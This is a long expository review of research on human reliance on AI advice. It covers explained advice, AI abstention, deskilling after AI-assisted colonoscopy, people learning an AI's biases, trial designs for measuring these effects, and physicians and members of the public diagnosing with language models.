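Developers often add an explanation to a recommendation, hoping people will notice bad reasoning, but an explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Four of Berger and colleagues' datasets included explained advice, in 16 versions such as heatmaps, similar examples and highlighted words. They contain another 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Explanations did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong. Dermatologists who saw explanations with the AI's skin cancer diagnoses were no more accurate than those who saw the diagnoses alone.

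The confirmation tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time, so asking a second person was little better than chance. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people would have done better to accept more of its advice.

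Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice. The software may require them to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. But people who have committed to an answer reject many corrections that are right, as already described. Having to ask for advice may not be enough to make people think. In the experiments on film details, people with AI almost never declined to answer, whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically.

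A more demanding form of AI help asks people for a plan and then comments on it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 people who chose investment funds on a simulated trading platform. Their imaginary client was a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. Participants used two assistants based on a language model. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy. ExtendAI asked participants to write down what they planned to change and why, then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold.

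The idea resembles the explanation of the chess results. People given a recommendation have to reason backwards from it to decide whether it makes sense, while people given comments on their own plan can keep reasoning forwards. Participants found that ExtendAI fitted their own thinking better, and they made slightly better decisions with it. But RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort, and they were evenly split over which they preferred. With 21 participants, the slight difference in results could easily be chance. A better decision is also hard to define here, since the right portfolio depends on how much risk the client will accept.

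Reicherts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with pilots that compared recommendations with continuous support, which highlighted relevant information such as constraints at nearby airports. Pilots accepted the continuous support more readily and over-relied on it less. They decided faster when they had both, so removing the recommendation altogether may be a mistake in a cockpit.

### When the AI gives no advice

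An AI can also abstain, giving no advice in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of fear of blame supports neutral outputs where a recommendation would leave the person's own information unused. But abstention may change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 455 people in the final analysis.

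Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debt. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. In the abstention group, participants knew that the AI would advise selectively. They saw only "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions from the third to the sixth. In the control group, the AI advised on every decision. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option other than the one the participant had chosen, in both groups.

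| Share of advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. Because the less confident outnumbered the self-rated experts by three to one, acceptance in the whole sample hardly changed. People's belief in their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their accuracy before seeing advice did not.

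Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts willing to accept advice. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions where these participants' first answer was wrong. Before the first abstention, the abstention group accepted 61% of the advice, and the control group, which received advice every time, accepted 57%. Afterwards, the abstention group accepted 67% and the control group 41%, although all the advice the control group received was right.

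Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own view. Among self-rated experts, the abstention group reported less mental burden than the control group (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). Other participants reported no difference. But in their analysis, lower burden accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase in acceptance. That figure is uncertain because the researchers did not assign burden at random and participants reported it only at the end.

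On the two decisions where the other group saw no advice, the AI recommended the alternative good option even to people in the control group who had already chosen well. Experts who are right but are given a different suggestion may reasonably start to ignore the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues found that control experts whom the AI disagreed with more often did not accept less advice later, but they had few such experts to compare. A third group, in which the AI confirmed good answers on those two decisions, would show whether withholding advice helps or contradicting good choices does harm.

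In this experiment, abstaining meant withholding correct advice on two of the eight decisions. A real system would try to withhold its worst advice instead, so it might lose less correct advice. But it would also have to make clear when it was giving no advice, as this experiment did by showing participants a message that none was available. In Skitka's flight simulator, people missed events that the aid did not announce, perhaps because they took silence to mean that all was well.

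### Less overreliance or less reliance

A design that stops people from following wrong advice may only make them follow less advice of any kind. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI accepted, on average, 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. If a warning made these people more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong, their criterion would change but their sensitivity would stay the same, in the terms used for the factory inspectors. Cutting their acceptance of wrong advice from 20% to 9% would then also cut their acceptance of right advice from 34% to about 18%.

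The warning would more than halve overreliance but still make decisions worse. In every 100 cases, people would avoid about 1.4 mistakes by rejecting wrong advice but make about 3.3 new ones by rejecting right advice. To avoid making decisions worse with this AI, a design would have to reduce acceptance of wrong advice by at least 1.6 percentage points for every point it reduces acceptance of right advice.

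An experiment can show that people have become more selective about advice only if it includes both right and wrong advice. In the chatbot experiments, money and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers and accept slightly more right ones, so they became more selective. The abstention experiment cannot show this, because all the advice was right and accepting more of it could never do harm. Acceptance among self-rated experts rose more when their first answer was wrong than when it was right, but the two increases did not clearly differ. These experts might also have accepted more wrong advice if they had been given any.

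The chess experiment has the same limitation. Attention signals give people no answer to copy, but they can still rely on the signals too much. A player who gets used to warnings may stop looking for danger in positions without one. To test this, researchers would have to leave some critical moments unmarked and see whether players used to warnings miss more of them than players who never had warnings.

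## Doctors and volunteers after the AI is taken away

The chess players made more mistakes on the moves right after a suggested one. Using an AI for weeks or months could have a more lasting effect on how well people decide without it. Deskilling is a decline in unaided performance caused by relying on automation. The best-known medical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Doctors remove the polyps known as adenomas because they can become cancerous.

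### Detection without AI in four Polish clinics

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. As part of a randomised trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The comparison leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, when doctors were getting used to it.

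The table shows the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell in every clinic, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

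Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. They cite an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes moved less when an AI was marking polyps. A lapse of attention is also more plausible than a loss of ability, because a few dozen examinations with AI seem too few to erase an ability built up over decades. The doctors in the Budzyń study had 28 years of experience on average, and by the end they had done an average of about 39 colonoscopies with AI, not counting excluded procedures.

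### What else changed that winter

When the study came out, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes between the two periods, and a good deal else changed in Poland.

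On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the clinics introduced the AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Adjusting for age and sex does not remove unrecorded differences between patients, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them.

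Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, yet here the detection rate with AI was lower than the unaided rate a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. We would expect lower rates both with and without AI if the new patients had fewer adenomas, but also if the doctors had become less careful and the AI made up only part of the loss.

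Rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they had been highest, from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. At the other two, they fell from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason, since a rate that is high partly by luck will tend to fall back. This could explain why rates fell more at some clinics than others. It explains the combined fall across all four less well, because the clinics were included because they had joined the trial, not because their rates were high.

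Similar Polish clinics that had no AI that winter would have made a useful comparison. If their detection rates had also fallen, by five points, the AI could account for only one point of the six-point drop.

### Objections and later trials

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that "deskilling" may be the wrong description. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. A doctor with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

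Consistent with this, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. But they were so rare that the data are also compatible with a rise or fall of about half.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that the detection rate excludes sessile serrated lesions, a different type of growth that can also lead to cancer. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed in a published reply that the loss might be larger if these lesions were included, because spotting them takes more mental effort. They also described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

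A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

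| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before they had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a fall slightly smaller than the Polish one remains possible.

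Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped and may have regained their habits over the following examinations. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since they gained nothing from it. A loss confined to polyps under 5 millimetres would also not show up in this trial.

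The Norwegian result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first. We would expect them to improve in that time even without AI, and that improvement could hide a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after the AI was introduced. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better results. But the study included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences between the doctors.

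### Volunteers who repeated an AI's errors

People may also learn something false from an AI and continue to apply it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with a made-up disease and an easy rule. Volunteers saw images of tissue containing dark and light cells, and had to call a sample diseased if more than half its cells were dark. (For half of the volunteers, the colours were reversed.) Some volunteers also saw a label from a supposed AI. The label was correct for most images, but samples with 40% dark cells were always wrongly labelled diseased.

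The first experiment had 169 students. Those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images of this kind, compared with 0.7 for those without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people, also tested volunteers after the AI was taken away. The table shows how often they misclassified these images.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
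| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Volunteers who had worked with the AI continued to make its mistake without it. Vicente and Matute chose at random who got the AI, so changes in the task or in the volunteers cannot explain this, though such changes might explain what happened in the Polish clinics. Volunteers who practised alone first made the mistake about as often once they got the AI as those who had it from the start, even though 81% of the volunteers in that experiment noticed that it made errors.

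The mistake also spread to images that were half dark and half light, for which neither the rule nor the AI had given an answer. In the second experiment, volunteers who had used the AI called 58% of these images diseased, compared with 43% for those who had always worked alone, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. In the third experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations.

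Vicente and Matute suggest that the volunteers may have been slow to resume looking carefully, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. The errors fit the second explanation better. Images with 60% dark cells were just as close to the boundary, so careless volunteers should have made mistakes on those too, but the volunteers got only 1–2% of them wrong after the AI was gone. In the terms used for the factory inspectors, their criterion had moved and their sensitivity seems to have stayed about the same.

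The experiments do not show how long a learned error lasts, because the unaided phase came straight after the assisted one. The volunteers had also known the correct rule for only a few minutes and never found out whether their answers were right. Doctors have far more experience to weigh against an AI's mistakes, though they too may wait a long time to find out whether they were right about a case.

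### Losing a skill and learning an error

The adenoma detection rate can fall because a doctor has stopped looking carefully and misses polyps of many kinds. It can also fall because the doctor has learned from an AI that a certain kind is harmless, and so sees those polyps but leaves them alone. Researchers could partly tell these causes apart by checking the video for polyps that the doctor examined but did not remove.

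The two problems also need different remedies. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Such practice could keep a doctor vigilant, but it would not necessarily correct a learned error, because the volunteers in the third experiment classified 40 images alone and their errors did not fall significantly. To correct it, people would probably need to be told the right answers.

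*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study, reports that people who were told an AI could be wrong acquired less of its bias. It also cites a case from Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. If those criteria were good, learning them would have improved the clinicians' judgement.

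### From human bias to AI bias and back

The experimenters invented the AI's error in the tissue experiments, but real systems often learn their errors from people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced how a bias passed from people to an AI and then to other people in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

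The researchers first asked 50 people to look at sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and say whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" for 53% of them. An image classifier trained on these answers then chose "sad" for 65% of new sets.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If an image gives no clue about which answer people chose, the best guess is always the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with invented training data in which 53% of the labels were "sad". The classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it chose "sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

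Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. Before working with the AI, they had chosen "sad" for 49.9% of sets. With the AI, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time, and 61.4% by the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so the change was in their own judgement.

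Glickman and Sharot tested whether a human adviser would have the same effect by giving other participants the answers of people, who had chosen "sad" for about 55% of sets. They also swapped the labels, so that some participants thought the AI was a person and others thought a person was the AI. The table shows how many percentage points the share of "sad" answers rose in each group of 50 people.

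| | Participants told it was an AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers came from the AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Answers came from people | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The increase in bias was not statistically significant with human advisers who were correctly described as human (0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.84 for the AI described as an AI). This was partly because the AI's answers were more biased. People also seem to have learned more from the same answers when they thought an AI had given them, but the evidence for this is weaker because the label had a statistically significant effect only on how the bias grew over time, not on its average level.

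Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one round, in which the bias passed from one group of people through an AI to another group. They did not train a second AI on the second group's answers. The bias might grow with each further round, or it might stop growing if people have other evidence. Participants who worked alone began with a small bias towards "sad" and lost it with practice.

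An accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's answer. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about the same size relative to each person's starting point.

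### Four effects of repeated use

These experiments and the colonoscopy studies measure different things, and it's easy to confuse them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that keep them apart. Let Y(past, now) be the average outcome when "past" says whether people had the AI in all their earlier cases and "now" says whether they have it in this one, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The effects are:

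- global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), always having the AI compared with never having it
- immediate effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), getting the AI for the first time
- habituation effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), having the AI as a regular user compared with having it for the first time
- skilling effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), losing the AI after regular use compared with never having had it.

Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels Y(0, 1) and leaves Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which is the global effect. A negative skilling effect is deskilling, and a positive one means the AI has taught people something useful.

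For an invented example, suppose doctors who have never used an AI diagnose 70 of every 100 patients correctly.

| Correct diagnoses per 100 patients | AI hidden now | AI shown now |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI before | 70 | 76 |
| Always used the AI before | 65 | 72 |

The immediate effect is +6 and the habituation effect is −4, so the global effect is +2. The AI still helps, but only a third as much as a short trial would suggest. The skilling effect is −5. If the AI is unavailable in more than two of every seven cases, and these interruptions don't restore the doctors' skill, the doctors will do worse overall than if they had never used it.

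If a hospital hid the AI from these regular users in some cases, it would compare 72 correct diagnoses with the AI to 65 without it and conclude that the AI added seven. But five of those seven would only make up for the skill the doctors had lost by using the AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that something similar has happened in trials of colonoscopy software. After the AI arrived in Poland, detection with it was 2.9 points higher than without it, but 3.1 points lower than before it arrived. The screening programme's suspension makes it unsafe to conclude that the clinics would have done better never to introduce the AI. That conclusion would hold if nothing else had changed, and 2.9 points would then be the benefit to doctors who were already used to the AI.

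Wang and Baiocchi also show how to interpret a benefit that changes over time. Suppose the global effect falls from +6 in the first month to +2 in the sixth. If a doctor who first gets the AI in the sixth month still gains 6, habituation accounts for the whole decline. If that doctor gains only 3, perhaps because everyone has become better at diagnosis, habituation accounts for 1 point of the 4-point decline.

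If the AI does harm at first but helps after repeated use, doctors could practise with it before using it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit then shrinks, doctors may be relying on it too much or ignoring it too often. These effects alone cannot show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users.

### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns some people to have the AI throughout and others to never have it. The rest either start without it and get it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. The table shows four of these groups at the fiftieth case, using figures from the invented example.

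| Group | Cases 1–49 | Case 50 | Correct per 100 doctors at case 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never has the AI | No AI | No AI | 70 |
| Gets the AI at case 50 | No AI | AI | 76 |
| Always has the AI | AI | AI | 72 |
| Loses the AI at case 50 | AI | No AI | 65 |

Comparing the first and last rows gives the skilling effect. All the groups reach their fiftieth case during the same trial, so an event such as the suspension of a screening programme would affect them in the same way and would not bias the comparison. Other groups start or stop at other times, which shows how the effects develop.

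By this definition, the skilling effect concerns the first case after the AI is removed. The Norwegian trial averaged results over up to a few hundred cases after removal, so it could miss a loss that lasted only a few days. Vicente and Matute's second experiment comes close to measuring the effect directly. In the phase without AI, volunteers who had used it were about 13 percentage points less accurate on the affected images than those who had not.

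The design has a weakness: it divides people into many groups, so each comparison uses only some of them. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when people adapted strongly, and about 3,700 when they adapted weakly. The Polish study had 19. Giving half of the doctors the AI throughout and the other half no AI is more efficient if a trial only needs to measure the global effect.

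### Why randomising case by case misleads

In many trials, including the one in Dane County, each person sees the AI's output in a random selection of their cases, so everyone is a part-time user. If people adapt, the cases with AI show how part-time users behave rather than how people would behave if they always had it.

Wang and Baiocchi examine three ways people can adapt to an AI. With growing automation bias, people agree with the AI more the longer they use it. With alert fatigue, they see so many mistaken alerts that they start to ignore correct ones. With gradual calibration, they learn to agree more when the AI is right and less when it is wrong.

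The table applies their formulas to a long trial of an AI that is right 75% of the time and appears in half of the cases. In each row, people who always had the AI would eventually change their rate of agreement with it by 20 percentage points.

| Adaptation | Change in agreement with constant use | Resulting change in accuracy | Change that the trial detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | +20 | +10 | +5 |
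| Alert fatigue | −20 | −10 | −5 |
| Gradual calibration | +20 when the AI is right, −20 when it is wrong | +20 | +10 |

People in the trial have had only half the exposure to the AI that they would have in constant use, so the trial captures only half of their adaptation. It therefore underestimates how useful the AI would be in constant use if people are learning to use it well, and overestimates this if they are learning to ignore it.

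Automation bias improves accuracy in this simple model because people are equally likely to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong, so they gain by following any AI that is right more than half the time. An expert who can recognise some of the AI's mistakes could lose accuracy by agreeing with it more. The models also leave out any skilling effect. If there is one, the cases without AI are misleading too, as in the hospital that compared 72 with 65.

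Repeated exposure to an AI can raise people's reliance on it, but can also lower it through alert fatigue. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues note that false markings can be exhausting. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, alert fatigue distorts a trial most when the AI is right 75% of the time. The distortion is smaller at higher accuracy because the AI makes fewer of the mistakes that put people off, and smaller at lower accuracy because people lose less by ignoring it.

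Most randomised trials of algorithmic assistance don't account for changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 did.

Their own design still assumes that people do not influence one another. Doctors in the same department may discuss the AI, and if they do, a hospital would have to randomise whole departments or sites. The design also assumes that the tool is fixed and recommends a single action. A language model answers in free text that depends on how the user phrases the question, and the model and the doctor may adapt to each other.

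## Physicians and patients consulting a language model

A language model's advice depends on what the user types. Every radiologist in the X-ray experiment saw the same prediction for a given film, but two people with the same headache can get different answers from a chatbot if they describe it differently. The chatbot may also suggest several conditions and give reasons for each, and the user has to work out which of them matter.

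A patient's consultation with a chatbot can fail at several points. She may not mention the stiff neck that would have suggested a bleed in the brain. She may overlook the right condition when the chatbot lists it among others. Even if she recognises the danger, she may decide to stay at home.

Suppose the model mentions the right condition with probability m, and the user then gives it as her answer with probability s. If the model doesn't mention it, she still thinks of it with probability u. Her chance of naming the right condition is

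m × s + (1 − m) × u.

If a language model names the correct condition in 90% of conversations, and the person consulting it gets the condition right in 50% of those conversations and 20% of the others, that person is right only 47% of the time overall.

### Physicians who received planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial that gave physicians a model's advice and tested what they did with it. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which taught them to write prompts and evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each case they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

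Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps in each answer, without knowing which group it came from. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports an average score of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

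Both groups received sound advice in three cases. If the errors did harm only in the cases where they appeared, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors also had no effect on participants who didn't consult it, those who did lost about 40 points in the same cases. But a physician who noticed a mistake in one case may have rejected good advice in the next, and the drop in the average score would include the effect of that underreliance.

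The trial also had no group without a model. If a physician would have scored 73% alone, then scoring 73% with flawed advice means the advice did not lower the score, and the physician only missed the benefit of good advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk, wrongly describes the 14-point difference as a loss relative to unassisted physicians.

The same summary attributes a 27.5-point gain in an earlier trial to AI training. This seems to be the trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. If so, the gain would come from having a model, because all 60 participants had the training and only some had a model. If the gain were as large for Qazi and colleagues' six cases, physicians whose model gave wrong advice half the time would still have scored about 13 points higher than physicians with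 no model. The two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, so this estimate is only a reason not to assume that the flawed advice was worse than none.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to how accurate three other language models had rated it. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

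The traffic light may work less well on a model's own mistakes than on errors that researchers insert into its answer. Other models can probably detect an inserted error easily, but models can share a misconception, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

### Reasons that come with the answer

A physician can check a stated reason against the patient, but not a bare probability. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument. They were most accurate with the step-by-step argument, even though the researchers had not corrected the model's errors.

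Other studies are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two of them. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent, confident wording makes automation bias worse, as many people suspect. Qazi and colleagues' trial doesn't test this either, because both groups received equally fluent advice. A test would have to give physicians the same wrong diagnosis in both confident and hesitant wording.

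### Physicians who wrote their own questions

In the best-known earlier trial, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. These physicians chose what to ask it, so the trial measures the combined effect of their questions, the model's answers and how they used those answers.

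Access to GPT-4 made little difference to the physicians' scores. The median was 76% with it and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 with a carefully developed prompt, its median score was 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without a model (95% interval 2 to 30).

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model. Nine of the 25 with access had used it at most once before. But the physicians may also have seen the right answer and kept their own, as the radiologists often did with numerical predictions. GPT-4 may also have scored higher partly because it was more thorough, since the scoring gave no points for evidence or next steps that a hurried physician left out. A later trial by Goh and colleagues tested patient-care tasks instead of diagnosis.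 According to the summary in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but again did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tried to close the gap without using a better model. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 physicians Goh and colleagues' cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Physicians pasted in the whole case, which largely prevented information from being left out. The system then compared its diagnoses with the physicians' and commented on the disagreements.

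| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Physicians did significantly better in both arrangements than with usual resources, and neither arrangement differed significantly from the other or from the model alone. Everett and colleagues credit the design, since GPT-4 alone had done about as well in Goh and colleagues' trial. But their participants also had more experience with AI: about 39% used generative AI at least once a week, whereas 16% of participants in the earlier trial used ChatGPT that often. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the model's opinion, so some of their improvement could come from taking a second look. That explanation doesn't apply to the physicians who saw the model's opinion first.

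Among physicians who answered before consulting the model, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also reports both a benefit and misplaced reliance.

### When the model repeats the physician's opinion

A physician who wants a second opinion from a language model may enter her own diagnosis first. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician entered them first, and 3% of the time when the model answered first. This happened even though the model had instructions to disregard what the physician thought.

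A model's agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence if the model was given her diagnosis. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. A model that is given only the case ranks pneumonia first for 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so its agreement should raise her estimate to 80%. If the model is also given her diagnosis of pneumonia, it might rank pneumonia first for 90% of patients who have it and 60% of those who don't. Its agreement should then raise her estimate only to 60%. A doctor who still concludes 80% has counted her own opinion twice, which is a form of the correlation neglect found among the radiologists.

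Keeping the doctor's opinion from the model would avoid this, but it may also withhold useful information, since a doctor who suspects pneumonia has often noticed something she hasn't written down. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians' input had both helpful and harmful effects on the model's recommendations.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

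Physicians in these trials received a complete case in medical language. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to describe the problem in their own words. In autumn 2024, they asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten everyday scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

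Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
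| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13) compared with people who used one, and did so in a little under half of their answers. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and about 43% of answers to that question were right. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, so they had much less correct information to give users on this question than on naming conditions.

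On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the answer. In the notation above, m was about 0.69 and s was at most about 0.5. If m were restored to 0.95 and s stayed at 0.5, participants would name a relevant condition in about 47% of cases, no better than people without a chatbot. Raising s to 0.9 without changing m would increase their share to 62%.

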